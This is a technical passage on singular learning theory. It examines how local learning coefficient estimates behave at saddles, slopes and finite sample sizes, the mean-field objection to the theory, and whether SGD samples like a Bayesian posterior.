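The LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the population loss, but researchers estimate it at checkpoints throughout training. Some checkpoints minimise the training loss without minimising the population loss. Others lie on a slope, where training is still reducing the loss, or near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Minibatch noise or a large learning rate can also keep a checkpoint above the bottom of its basin.

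*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) summarises a result that, under quite strong assumptions, critical points with high loss are typically saddles, while those with low loss are minima. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studies induction heads, the parts of a transformer that continue a repeated pattern by copying what came next the last time. It includes a toy model that multiplies three vectors together, and proves that the point where all three are zero is a saddle. Training stays on a long plateau there before the loss drops. Replacing the vectors with single numbers a, b and c, and setting the target product to 1, gives the loss ½(1 − abc)².

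### The volume law away from a minimum

The volume law concerns the set of parameters in a small ball around w* whose loss is below L(w*) + ε. If w* is a local minimum, the volume of this set shrinks to zero with ε. If w* is on a slope, about half the ball has a lower loss than w*, so the volume approaches about half that of the ball and the exponent is 0.

One could instead measure the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of L(w*), above or below. If the gradient g at w* is nonzero, these parameters form a thin slab of thickness 2ε/|g|, so the volume is proportional to ε and the exponent is 1. This is true for any number of parameters, so the exponent gives no information about the network.

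At the saddle of w₁² − w₂², the one-sided volume also approaches half the volume of the ball. For the two-sided volume, substituting s = w₁ − w₂ and t = w₁ + w₂ turns the condition into |st| < ε. The area is then proportional to ε(1 + log(1/ε)), so the exponent is 1 and the multiplicity is 2. For the toy loss ½(1 − abc)², the leading term of the change in loss near the origin is −abc, and the two-sided volume has exponent 1 and multiplicity 3.

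At any point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum, the two-sided exponent is at most 1. Parallel lines run through the ball from a region of higher loss to a region of lower loss, and each line crosses the level L(w*). Because the slope of the loss is bounded, the loss along each line stays within ε of L(w*) for a length at least proportional to ε, so the volume where the loss is within ε of L(w*) cannot shrink faster than ε. The exponent can be smaller than 1 (it is 1/3 for the loss w³ at zero), but it cannot reach the hundreds, where many LLC estimates for real networks lie.

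Strictly, these exponents also apply at a minimum of the training loss, because the population loss usually has a small nonzero gradient there, but they describe the volume only at very small tolerances. In a regular model with d parameters, the population loss at the trained parameter is on average about d/(2n) above its minimum. At tolerances well above that gap, the volume grows almost as it does around the true minimum. The estimator works at a tolerance of about λ/(nβ), which is log n times the gap when β = 1/log n. With a million examples, the volume's exponent at that tolerance is about 93% of d/2.

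### What the estimator returns

The formulas in this part are calculated directly from the estimator's definition and are not published results. They assume exact averages over the Gaussian-localised distribution.

Suppose that w* lies in a basin whose lowest training loss is L_min, and that the pull is weak enough for the sampler to settle at the bottom. The estimate then splits into two parts:

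λ̂(w*) = nβ(E^β[L_n(w)] − L_min) − nβ(L_n(w*) − L_min).

The LLC estimate at w* is the estimate at the bottom of the basin minus nβ times the excess loss at w*. For a quadratic basin, the estimate at the bottom is the true value, d/2. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, an excess loss of 0.001 lowers the estimate by about 72. That is a 7% error if the LLC is 1,000, but it makes the estimate negative if the LLC is 50.

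At a global minimum of the training loss, the excess is zero, and the estimate cannot be negative if the averages are exact. The main risk there is that the estimate is too high, as in the earlier example of a memorised training set.

Suppose SGD has settled into random motion around the bottom of a quadratic basin, and the model reproduces the true distribution at the bottom. With learning rate η and batch size b, SGD noise raises the loss by an average of ηh/(2b(2 − ηh)) for each direction of curvature h. For 1,000 directions of curvature 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 512, the total increase is 0.051. These directions contribute 500 to the LLC, but the increase in loss lowers the estimate by about 3,720, to −3,220. At nβ = 30, a value some researchers fix by hand, the same increase lowers the estimate by only 1.5.

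This noise disappears if the network fits every training example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero. A learning rate near the stability limit can still make the parameters bounce between the walls of a narrow valley. If they bounce 0.02 to either side of the bottom in a direction of curvature 10, the loss rises by 0.002, which lowers the estimate by about 145 at nβ = 72,400. A simple check is to continue training from the checkpoint with a much smaller learning rate and see how far the loss falls.

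**A slope.** If the loss is a plane with gradient g over the region the sampler reaches, the localised distribution is a Gaussian whose centre lies nβ|g|/γ downhill from w*. Its average loss is nβ|g|²/γ below L_n(w*), so

λ̂(w*) = −(nβ)²|g|²/γ.

For |g| = 0.01, nβ = 72,400 and γ = 100, the estimate is about −5,200. The centre would be 7.2 away from w*, and a real loss would probably not stay linear over that distance. With the same |g| and γ but nβ = 30, the estimate is only −0.0009.

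Short chains also limit how much the sampler's downhill movement lowers the estimate. In the ResNet18 experiments of Lau and colleagues, a chain of 3,000 sampler steps moves downhill about as far as 140 steps of SGD at a learning rate of 0.01. If those 140 steps would reduce the loss at a checkpoint by 0.01, the estimate there would be about 46 too low. The underestimate should therefore be largest early in training, when the loss falls fastest.

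At a saddle point w*, if the loss has curvature −h in some direction, the sampler stays near w* only if γ, the strength of the pull toward w*, is greater than nβh. That direction then contributes −½nβh/(γ − nβh) to the estimate. For example, with h = 0.001 and nβ = 72,400, γ must exceed 72.4, and at γ = 100 the contribution is −1.3. If γ is too small, the sampler moves downhill until the loss curves upward again.

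At the origin, a saddle of the toy loss ½(1 − abc)², the estimated learning coefficient depends strongly on nβ. With γ = 100 and nβ = 72,400, a sampler run for long enough leaves the origin and settles near the minima, where abc = 1, so the estimate is about −36,200. With nβ = 30, the sampler stays near the origin and the estimate is almost exactly zero. An extremely degenerate minimum would also give an estimate near zero, so a low, stable estimate on a plateau does not show that the network has reached a minimum.

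### Negative estimates in practice

Lau and colleagues warn that learning coefficient estimates can be negative when w* is not near a local minimum, or when it is at one but the chain moves into a region of lower loss. They suggest smaller steps or a shorter chain, at the risk of exploring too little. They also suggest a larger γ, but this can overwhelm the gradient of the loss and make the sampler insensitive to the local geometry. Their general advice to combine smaller steps with a longer chain helps if large steps took the chain out of the basin, but on a slope a longer chain continues downhill.

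Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) encountered the second problem in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, which studies a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs them. At many critical points of its loss, the nonzero columns of the weight matrix form a regular polygon. The pentagon has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.06874, while the hexagon has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. Some sampling chains that started at one critical point dropped into a phase with lower loss, and some LLC estimates were negative.

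The remedy was to tune the step size for individual cases and to discard any chain with more than 5% of its samples below the critical point's loss. The known losses show how much error this threshold allows. With 5,000 examples and β = 1/log n, a chain that started at the pentagon but spent all its time at the hexagon would give a learning coefficient of about −3.6 instead of 7. A chain that spent 5% of its time there would give about 6.5.

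At a saddle, discarding chains also makes the estimate too high, because the remaining chains are the ones that did not reach lower loss. On a slope, the rule would discard almost every chain. A researcher could therefore report the share of discarded chains as a rough test of whether a checkpoint is near a minimum.

### A stronger pull

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked LLC estimates throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. The researchers acknowledge that the LLC is defined only at local minima, but point out that the estimator's formula can be evaluated at any point.

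They give three reasons for using the estimator throughout training: their own estimates were stable when γ was large enough, Lau and colleagues recovered the learning coefficient of a nearby minimum from trained parameters, and Chen and colleagues found the estimator reliable throughout training. They also speculate that the estimate at a checkpoint that is not a local minimum might be the LLC of a different loss function.

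The first reason applies mainly to the end of training, because the deep linear networks in that test were probably close to an exact minimum. The second is based on a network with only a few parameters. The third shows that the measurement is repeatable but doesn't establish what it measures.

A direct calculation shows why a strong pull stabilises the estimate. Suppose a network is at a minimum along 1,000 directions of curvature 1, and the loss has a slope of 0.01 and no curvature along one other direction. With nβ = 72,400, the estimates are as follows.

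| γ | From the curved directions | From the slope | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 499 | −5,239 | −4,740 |
| 1,000 | 493 | −524 | −31 |
| 10,000 | 439 | −52 | 387 |
| 100,000 | 210 | −5 | 205 |

The curved directions contribute 500 to the LLC. Increasing γ removes the effect of the slope but also shrinks their contribution to the estimate, and no value of γ in the table gives an estimate near 500. The contribution of directions with less curvature would disappear at smaller values of γ.

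When the pull is very strong, the estimate at any point where the loss is smooth is approximately

λ̂(w*) ≈ (nβ/γ)(½ tr H − nβ|g|²),

where tr H is the trace of the Hessian at w*. Unlike the LLC, the trace depends on how the weights are scaled. The formula also gives a simple test. If doubling γ halves the estimate, the pull determines its size, and the estimate mainly measures curvature.

In this limit, γ affects the size of the estimate but not its sign, which depends on whether tr H is greater than 2nβ|g|². A very short chain has the same weakness, because shortening it further reduces the effects of slope and curvature in equal proportion. Reducing nβ does reduce the slope's relative effect, but it also makes the loss tolerance coarser.

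### A checkpoint's neighbourhood as its own model

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* calls the neighbourhood of a checkpoint, together with its Gaussian prior, a "local Bayesian model". This model has a posterior and a free energy whether or not the checkpoint is a minimum. But how its free energy grows with n depends on the lowest loss in the neighbourhood, which may not be at the checkpoint.

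If the loss is linear across the neighbourhood, with a nonzero gradient, the learning coefficient depends on the shape of the boundary the researcher chose. In a ball, the lowest point is on the surface, and the points with loss within ε of the minimum form a small cap around it. The cap's volume is proportional to ε^((d+1)/2), where d is the number of parameters, so the local model's learning coefficient is (d + 1)/2 and depends only on d. In a cube with the gradient pointing towards a corner, the coefficient is d.

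Susceptibilities avoid part of this problem. A susceptibility measures how much an average over the local distribution changes when the data distribution changes slightly. It doesn't subtract the loss at the checkpoint, so excess loss does not enter directly, although the sampler can still drift away. The paper accepts sampler settings only if the loss rises above its value at the checkpoint and then levels off, and it looks for one setting that passes at every checkpoint tested. This excludes settings under which the sampler visibly moves downhill, but it doesn't establish that the checkpoints are minima, since a strong pull toward the checkpoint or a small nβ can produce the same pattern.

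The best evidence for the approach in that paper is a successful prediction. A transformer with 15 million parameters learned to generate 16 × 16 grids in which occupied cells form a connected path from bottom to top. Susceptibilities at the cells needed for the path suggested that the model would learn connectivity faster from grids with a lower probability of occupied cells. Retraining with more such grids confirmed this. The result shows that averages over the local distribution can contain useful information about training even if they do not measure the exponent of a volume law. The paper did not systematically test how the results depend on the sampler's settings.

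### Changing the loss so that the checkpoint is a minimum

In an experiment on deep linear networks, Furman and Lau instead replace the training labels with the checkpoint's own outputs. The checkpoint then fits the data exactly, so it is a global minimum of the new loss, and relatively finite variance holds automatically.

They used this to follow networks that start from small random weights and learn a 5 × 5 diagonal matrix with entries 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Such networks can pass near a series of saddles, where they have learned only some of the entries. For a network with one hidden layer of width 5, Aoyagi's formula gives learning coefficients of 9.5, 10.5, 11.5, 12, 12.5 and 12.5 for functions of rank 0 to 5. With the new labels, the learning coefficient can therefore track the growing rank of the network's function, even though the saddles are not local minima of the original loss.

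The same change works for the toy loss. The network's output is zero at the origin, so the new loss is ½a²b²c². It has a learning coefficient of 1/2 and a multiplicity of 3. The original loss gave a one-sided exponent of 0.

The new coefficient measures how many ways the parameters can change without changing the network's current function. It does not measure whether changing the parameters would improve performance on the original task, because the true labels no longer appear in the loss. Explaining why training leaves a plateau therefore still requires the original loss. The new coefficient also has no direct role in the free energy of the original training problem, so it cannot predict which region the original posterior concentrates in.

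### How far the theorems extend

The free energy formula extends to some suboptimal solutions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* proves a version for agents that learn from rewards. This version replaces the population loss with regret, the gap between an agent's average return and the best possible return. It covers local minima that are not global, provided a form of relatively finite variance holds around them. This condition is unnecessary when the formula uses the population regret itself instead of an estimate from data.

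The paper also applies the estimator to checkpoints throughout the training of an agent that looks for a goal on an 11 × 11 grid. In an early phase, the agent moves up or left with equal probability wherever the goal is, and the average estimate is 28. This phase is probably not a local minimum, because when the goal is directly above the agent, even a slightly higher probability of moving up reduces the regret. It could be one only if the network's parameters cannot produce that small change in behaviour. The theorem therefore may not apply to this phase, even though the estimate is positive and fairly consistent across training runs.

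*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* works directly with the loss on a fixed dataset, so its theory can be applied at a minimum of the training loss. Its results cover global minima and can be adapted to connected sets of local minima. The paper leaves open whether a similar theory could describe SGD near, but not at, such minima. Neither work gives a learning coefficient for a point on a slope or at a saddle.

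### Reading the estimate as a statistic

One can also report the estimate without claiming that it approximates an LLC. It is still nβ times the average change in loss under a stated sampling procedure, which is defined at any parameter. A negative value then means that the sampled parameters nearby had lower loss on average. Readers need nβ, γ, the step size and the chain length to interpret the estimate, because it no longer approximates a quantity independent of them.

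Under this reading, the LLC estimate can change during training for more than one reason. Suppose a network approaches a single minimum, whose LLC is fixed, and its excess loss falls from 0.01 to 0.001. With a weak pull, the estimate rises by about 650 at nβ = 72,400, but by only 0.27 at nβ = 30. A rising curve can therefore reflect convergence alone. To attribute it to a change in degeneracy, researchers need to show that the rise is much larger than nβ times the fall in excess loss.

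## Whether the asymptotic formulas hold at finite sample size

Watanabe's theorems keep the model fixed and let the number of examples n grow without limit. Deep learning often works far from that limit. For example, Lau and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with about 11 million parameters on only 50,000 images. So even at an exact minimum of the population loss where the free energy formula's other hypotheses hold, the formula may only be accurate for datasets much larger than the real one.

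### A remainder that grows with the number of parameters

For a fixed model, the O_P(1) remainder in the free energy formula stays bounded as n grows. A larger model can have a larger bound, and the theorem does not limit how fast the bound grows with the number of parameters d.

Take a regular model with an exactly quadratic training loss, whose Hessian H has eigenvalues h₁, …, h_d, and a Gaussian prior of variance 1 centred at the minimum. The free energy then exceeds n times the minimum loss by

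½ Σ log(1 + n h_i) ≈ (d/2) log n + ½ log det H,

where the approximation needs every n h_i to be large. The first term is λ log n. The second is part of the remainder, but it is a sum over d directions, so it usually grows with d. It is larger in size than λ log n if the geometric mean of the curvatures is below 1/n or above n.

For a network with a million parameters, all with curvature 0.0001, and a million training examples, λ log n is 6.9 million and ½ log det H is −4.6 million. The true penalty is their sum, 2.3 million, which is a third of λ log n. Doubling the number of such parameters doubles both terms, so the ratio stays the same. More data makes ½ log det H smaller relative to λ log n, but its magnitude would fall below a tenth of λ log n only at about 10⁴⁰ examples.

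The WBIC also misses the log det H term. Its penalty in this example is 6.1 million, almost as far off as λ log n. The LLC estimate is much more accurate because it measures how the average loss responds to temperature, which a constant in the free energy doesn't affect. With γ = 1 the estimate is about 439,000, compared with a true value of 500,000. An LLC estimate can therefore be nearly right even when the free energy calculated from it is badly wrong.

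Finite sample size matters when researchers use LLCs to predict which of two minima the posterior prefers. Suppose two minima of a million-parameter network have equal loss. The first is flat in 2,000 directions and has curvature 1 in the rest, so its LLC is 499,000. The second has curvature 0.9 in every direction, so its LLC is 500,000. At a million examples, the lower LLC raises the first minimum's log posterior probability by 13,800, but the lower curvature raises the second's by 52,700. The posterior would favour the second until the number of examples reached nearly 10²³.

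### A crossover between two exponents

The earlier loss w⁴ + 0.001w² shows a similar problem with a single parameter. More generally, let the excess loss be

K(w) = a²w² + w⁴,

where a is small but not zero. The LLC is 1/2, but the w⁴ term, whose own coefficient is 1/4, is the larger one wherever |w| is above a. With n examples, the posterior on w⁴ spreads to a distance of about n^(−1/4). The quadratic term only takes over once this distance is less than a, which happens when n passes about a⁻⁴. For a = 0.1, that is 10,000 examples.

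If the free energy formula had no remainder and m were 1, the free energy would rise by exactly λ for each unit of log n. The table gives the actual slope for a = 0.1 and the LLC estimate at β = 1/log n. Neither column includes the effects of sampling noise or the Gaussian pull.

| Examples n | Slope of the free energy in log n | LLC estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
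| 1 million | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 100 million | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The estimate lags behind the slope because tempering weakens the data. At a million examples, the estimate equals the slope at 72,400.

The crossover also explains the large remainder. Until n reaches a⁻⁴, the free energy rises at roughly 1/4 per unit of log n instead of 1/2, which lowers it by about ¼ log(a⁻⁴) = log(1/a), or 2.3 for a = 0.1. In the formula for large n, this reduction appears as the negative constant log a, which is part of ½ log det H. The reduction is negligible for one parameter, but for 100,000 such directions it would total 230,000.

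An LLC estimate at finite n therefore describes the loss at one scale. A real network could have directions with many different values of a, each with its own crossover. The estimate would then rise gradually over many orders of magnitude of n, without settling at a value we could call the learning coefficient.

### When the network fits every training example

The analysis so far uses the training loss in place of the population loss. For a network with more parameters than examples, the two can have very different minima. Suppose a network with d parameters and M outputs is trained on squared error and fits all n examples exactly. Its parameters then satisfy nM equations. Where these equations are independent to first order, their solutions form a smooth surface of dimension d − nM, and the training loss curves quadratically in the other nM directions. The learning coefficient of the training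 loss at these points is nM/2, which depends on the size of the dataset and not on the architecture.

Fitting a straight line y = w₁ + w₂x shows how the training loss and the population loss can have different learning coefficients. With one example, every line through that point has zero training loss, so the solutions form a line in parameter space and the training loss has a coefficient of 1/2. A second example with a different x leaves a single solution and raises the coefficient to 1, which is also the coefficient of the population loss. If ResNet18 fitted the ten outputs for each CIFAR10 training image exactly, and the equations were independent, the training loss would have a coefficient of 250,000 and be flat in more than 10 million directions. Moving along many of those directions would change the network's behaviour on new images, so the population loss would not be flat along them.

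At an exact fit, the Hessian of the training loss has rank at most nM, so if the loss is close to quadratic, the LLC estimate cannot exceed nM/2. Lakkapragada's polynomials of degree 1,000, fitted to 500 examples, have an LLC of 500.5, but accurate sampling could not have given an estimate above 250, whatever the sampler settings.

Running the sampler on new examples would bring the measured loss closer to the population loss. However, the trained parameter would probably not minimise the loss on those examples, which would bring back the errors that come from estimating away from a minimum.

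The two kinds of minimum also arise in different limits. Watanabe's theory takes the sample size to infinity, whereas *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* keeps the sample fixed and takes the learning rate to zero. The paper leaves a rigorous connection between the two as an open problem.

### What n means when a model reads each token once

Large language models often see each piece of training text only once, so each minibatch is new and its gradient equals, on average, the gradient of the population loss. The network cannot fit a fixed training set exactly, so the gap between training loss and population loss mostly disappears. But it becomes unclear which number to use for n, the sample size in the asymptotic formulas.

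If a model trains on 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in documents of 1,000 tokens each, counting tokens as examples and setting β = 1/log n gives nβ = 434 million. Counting documents instead gives nβ = 620,000, but a document's loss is the sum of the losses on its 1,000 tokens, so this is equivalent to 620 million on the per-token scale. The choice between tokens and documents changes the scale of the estimate by a factor of only 1.4.

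It matters much more whether n counts all the training data or only the tokens read so far. After 1% of training, the tokens read so far give nβ = 5.4 million, 80 times smaller than the value for the full dataset. If n rises from checkpoint to checkpoint, the LLC estimate can rise even if the parameters don't change, as the last column of the table shows. Fixing nβ for the whole run avoids this, but a hand-picked value such as nβ = 30 is what β = 1/log n would give for only about 150 examples.

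### Bounds for overparameterised ReLU networks

Some results do hold at finite n. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, study a ReLU network that learns from data generated by a smaller ReLU network with Gaussian noise. They begin with an inequality that is true for every n:

E[F_n] ≤ nS − log ∫_W exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

Here S is the population loss of the true distribution, and W is any set of parameters where the prior φ is positive. The inequality holds because, on average over datasets, sampling noise can only lower the free energy.

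They then choose W so that the integral is easy to bound. The weights that reproduce the smaller network must lie within about 1/√n of their correct values. The surplus weights can vary over fixed intervals, with signs that either switch the surplus ReLU units off or let the extra layers pass their inputs through. For parameters in W, nK(w) stays bounded. Each of the required weights reduces the volume of W by a factor of order 1/√n and so adds ½ log n to the bound. The result is

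E[F_n] ≤ nS + λ_R log n + C.

If the inputs are bounded or never negative, λ_R is half the number of weights and biases in the smaller network. For example, a generating network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output has 241 parameters, so λ_R is 120.5. Widening the learner to 1,000 hidden units or adding layers does not change that value. For other inputs, the bound includes an extra term for surplus units in the first hidden layer, and at a width of 1,000 this term is 490.

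This result needs no analytic activation function, and it shows that surplus parameters need not increase the coefficient of log n. But the theorem doesn't limit how C grows with the size of the learner. Suppose the learner has a million surplus weights, and the prior gives each a probability of one half of having the sign that W requires. Each weight then adds log 2 to C, about 693,000 in total. With a million examples, λ_R log n is 1,665, and it would exceed C only if log n passed 5,750. The true free energy may be far below this bound, since parameters outside W also contribute. But the bound guarantees little at realistic n when C can be this large, even if the coefficient of log n is small.

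Nagayasu and Watanabe add that their inequality still holds when the truth is not exactly realisable, provided the smallest excess loss is much less than 1/n. With a million examples, this means that some parameter's loss must be much less than 0.000001 above the best possible loss.

### Learning capacity as a function of the number of examples

If the coefficient depends on n, one can measure it as a function of n. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, define the learning capacity of a model from U(N), which is approximately its average test loss after N examples:

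C(N) = −N² dU/dN.

If the test loss follows Watanabe's formula, U(N) = L(w₀) + λ/N, then the capacity C(N) equals λ at every N. So if the capacity changes with N, the sample size is still too small for a single exponent λ to describe the test loss.

To measure the capacity, they trained networks on random subsets of a dataset and recorded the loss on held-out examples. They trained 100 networks at each of roughly 15 sample sizes, using four subsets, five cross-validation folds and five random starts. Differentiating noisy losses amplifies the noise, so they fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to the capacity as a function of log N.

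| Network and data | Weights | Capacity at the largest N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 |
| All-convolutional, CIFAR10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |
| LSTM, WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 |

The largest N was 2 million for WikiText-2 and 50,000 for the images. The capacity was low and nearly constant at small N, then rose over an intermediate range. It levelled off for many of the networks, but was still rising at the largest N for the all-convolutional network and the LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

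These results support the concern that a coefficient measured at one sample size may not hold at another. They are weaker evidence that the coefficients that levelled off have reached their asymptotic values. The fitted S-shaped curve has a plateau by construction, although a polynomial fit gave similar results, and the uncertainties for MNIST are almost as large as the estimates. A plateau can also be temporary. For K(w) = a²w² + w⁴ with a = 0.001, the slope of the free energy stays near 1/4 until n approaches 10¹², then rises to 1/2. The networks also came from ordinary training, so their test losses need not match those of a Bayesian posterior.

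### The mean-field objection

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher at Principles of Intelligence, accepts that singular learning theory is correct for a fixed network when the sample size n is large enough. But he claims that realistic networks never have that much data, and that a different approximation describes their posterior better.

Part of his argument is that almost any small change to the loss removes a singularity. In the crossover example, any nonzero a changes the LLC from 1/4 to 1/2. A real network usually solves its task only approximately, so he expects its exact LLC to be close to that of a regular model, apart from small corrections for symmetries of the architecture. The theory's prediction for the idealised loss would then apply, if at all, only over a limited range of n. He adds that the number of examples needed to guarantee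 the asymptotic formula can grow exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. For instance, if a is a product of ten weights that each equal 1/2, the crossover comes at about a trillion examples.

Mean-field theory takes its limits in a different order, letting the width of the network grow instead of fixing the network and adding data. In a very wide network, each hidden unit has little influence on the output, so under the posterior the units behave like independent draws from one distribution. That distribution depends on the other units only through their average effect. Vaintrob says the leading term of the free energy is then a fixed contribution per unit, given by an integral over the distribution of weights. This contribution need not be rational, unlike a learning coefficient, which always is.

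Even in a simple model, the slope of the free energy in log n can depend on whether the sample size n or the number of parameters D goes to infinity first. Suppose the D parameters are independent and each adds w²/D + w⁴ to the excess loss. If n grows with D fixed, the learning coefficient is D/2. If D grows with n fixed, the quadratic terms vanish and the slope approaches D/4. The change happens at around n = D² examples, which is 100 million for D = 10,000.

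Vaintrob's main example is modular addition, where a network learns to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime P. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel analyse this task in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023), using a network whose hidden units square their inputs. They assume the network is trained to equilibrium by Langevin dynamics with weight decay, which samples a Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior and label noise σ². For P = 401 and 1,000 hidden units, their equations predict that every unit fluctuates around zero when the noise is high. They also predict that some units take on wave-like patterns that help with the addition when σ² is below about 0.227, and that nearly all units do when it is below about 0.175.

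The experimental evidence for modular addition is narrower than Vaintrob suggests. Rubin and colleagues solved the equations for this task numerically, using all P² pairs of numbers as data, and found the results consistent with weight patterns from earlier experiments. They tested trained networks on a different task, learning a cubic polynomial. They trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, starting from 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples, and agreement with the theory improved as the system grew. They predicted weights and outputs, and Vaintrob made the comparison with learning coefficients.

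Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, trained recurrent networks by SGLD to produce a wave over ten time steps. The correlations between the networks' internal activities approached the mean-field predictions as width increased, and already matched them well at finite width. This also supports the mean-field limit for wide networks at equilibrium, but Bauer and colleagues did not test it against singular learning theory.

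Vaintrob's other example is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. The singular values of a matrix measure the strengths of its independent components. Singular learning theory gives a special prediction when some singular values are exactly zero and a clear gap separates them from the rest. He says that in trained networks, most singular values instead fall off smoothly, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α) for α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the 500th and 501st values differ by less than 0.1%, so any cutoff between "zero" and "nonzero" is arbitrary.

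High dimension makes this worse. In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with α = 0.4 and a largest singular value of 1, the smallest is about 0.063. If each example measures every entry with noise of variance 1, about 250 examples would be enough to detect a component of that strength if its direction were already known. But after n examples, the errors in the million entries combine into spurious components with strengths up to about 2√(1,000/n), which falls below 0.063 only when n reaches about a million. Vaintrob reports that, for such matrices, the singular prediction gets even the power law for the free energy wrong, but he omits the derivation.

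More recent work studies Bayesian learning without relying on singularities. In the talk *ML, Mean Field Theory and complexity*, Vaintrob (2026) presented a result with Kaarel Hanni that, for networks of fixed depth, a model generalises well under Bayesian learning at any width if and only if it does so at infinite width in the mean-field regime. In later posts, Vaintrob describes papers, written with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, which claim that for several reasonable priors over weights, Bayesian learning favours functions that small circuits can compute. If these results hold up, they would explain a preference for simple solutions without an expansion around a singularity.

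Those who use LLC estimates only to compare networks can accept much of this objection. Vaintrob values the measurements. He and Nina Panickssery found that the LLC estimate tracks the description length of the algorithm a network learns for modular addition and differs between networks that generalise and networks that memorise. He would prefer to call the estimate a heat capacity, and he still hopes that singularities in some smaller set of variables other than the weights will turn out to matter.

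An experiment could address the remaining disagreement about whether a singularity explains the value of the estimate. It would estimate the LLC at one checkpoint for values of nβ from, say, 10³ to 10⁸, with chains long enough and a pull toward the checkpoint weak enough not to determine the result. The estimate should stay nearly constant if one singularity governs the loss over that range, but keep rising if many nearly flat directions cross over at different scales. Vaintrob says that LLC estimates do not level off as the theory predicts, but his post includes no measurements.

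## How far SGD behaves like sampling from a posterior

Singular learning theory predicts how the posterior divides its probability between regions of parameter space. Those predictions would apply directly to SGD if training sampled parameters from the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that a posterior sampler lands in a minimum's basin with probability proportional to the basin's marginal likelihood, so it lands more often in basins with low free energy. Whether SGD does the same depends on its noise, the shape of the loss and the length of training.

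### SGD near a quadratic minimum

The classical link comes from Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei, who in 2017 modelled SGD with a constant learning rate as a continuous random motion around a minimum. They assumed that the loss is quadratic there, with Hessian H, and that the gradients of single examples have the same covariance matrix C everywhere. With a small learning rate η and batch size b, the parameters settle into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum. Its covariance Σ satisfies

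HΣ + ΣH = (η/b) C.

If the noise is equally strong in every direction (isotropic), then C = σ²I and Σ = (ησ²/2b) H⁻¹. A tempered posterior around the same minimum has covariance H⁻¹/(nβ). SGD therefore samples from the tempered posterior with nβ = 2b/(ησ²), which is 20,000 for η = 0.01, b = 100 and σ² = 1.

Real minibatch noise varies with direction. When the model reproduces the true distribution at the minimum, C equals H, and the equation gives Σ = (η/2b) I. SGD then spreads equally far in all directions, whereas the posterior spreads further in the flatter ones. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei chose the learning rate that brings the two Gaussians closest together, which for d parameters is 2bd/(n tr C). For example, with two directions of curvature 1 and 0.01, a million examples and batches of 100, this learning rate gives SGD about twice the posterior's variance in the steep direction and about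 a fiftieth of it in the flat one.

SGD also takes time to settle, about 1/(ηh) steps in a direction of curvature h, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.01, that is 100 steps for a curvature of 1 and a million for a curvature of 0.0001.

### Noise that changes with position

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) object in *Almost Bayesian* that this argument needs quadratic minima, which neural networks generally lack. However, the noise is a bigger problem for the argument than the shape of the loss. If the noise were isotropic and constant, the long-run density would be proportional to exp(−2bL_n/(ησ²)) for a loss of any shape, provided this function has a finite integral. But near a degenerate minimum, minibatch noise is usually far from constant.

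The model y = a²x + noise shows how SGD can fail to behave like sampling from a posterior. Let the true function be y = 0, and let the inputs and noise have variance 1. When a is small, each SGD step multiplies it by about 1 + 2ηc, where c is the average of xy over a minibatch of size b. The SGD noise in a is therefore proportional to a and disappears at a = 0. On average, log|a| changes by about 2ηĉ − 2η²/b per step, where ĉ is the average of xy over the whole dataset. So a shrinks towards zero whenever ĉ is less than η/b.

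With a million examples, ĉ is typically about 0.001 in size. If it is positive, the training loss has its minima near a = ±0.03 and a local maximum at a = 0. The posterior puts most of its probability around the two minima. But with η = 0.1 and b = 32, η/b is 0.003, and SGD shrinks a by a factor of e about every 2,400 steps. It ends at a = 0, which is also the degenerate point of the population loss. No tempered posterior concentrates there, because its density is higher at the minima at every temperature.

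The post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* tests the hypothesis that, after many steps on a degenerate landscape, SGD's parameters are distributed like a low-temperature posterior. The hypothesis fails in the post's model, although SGD ends at the more degenerate point.

*Stochastic Collapse* (2023) reports a similar effect in larger networks. SGD often collapses to simpler subnetworks, in which some units have vanished or duplicate one another, and the paper attributes this to gradient noise. These subnetworks are typically degenerate, so a network that reaches one has moved in the direction that singular learning theory predicts for the posterior, but for a different reason.

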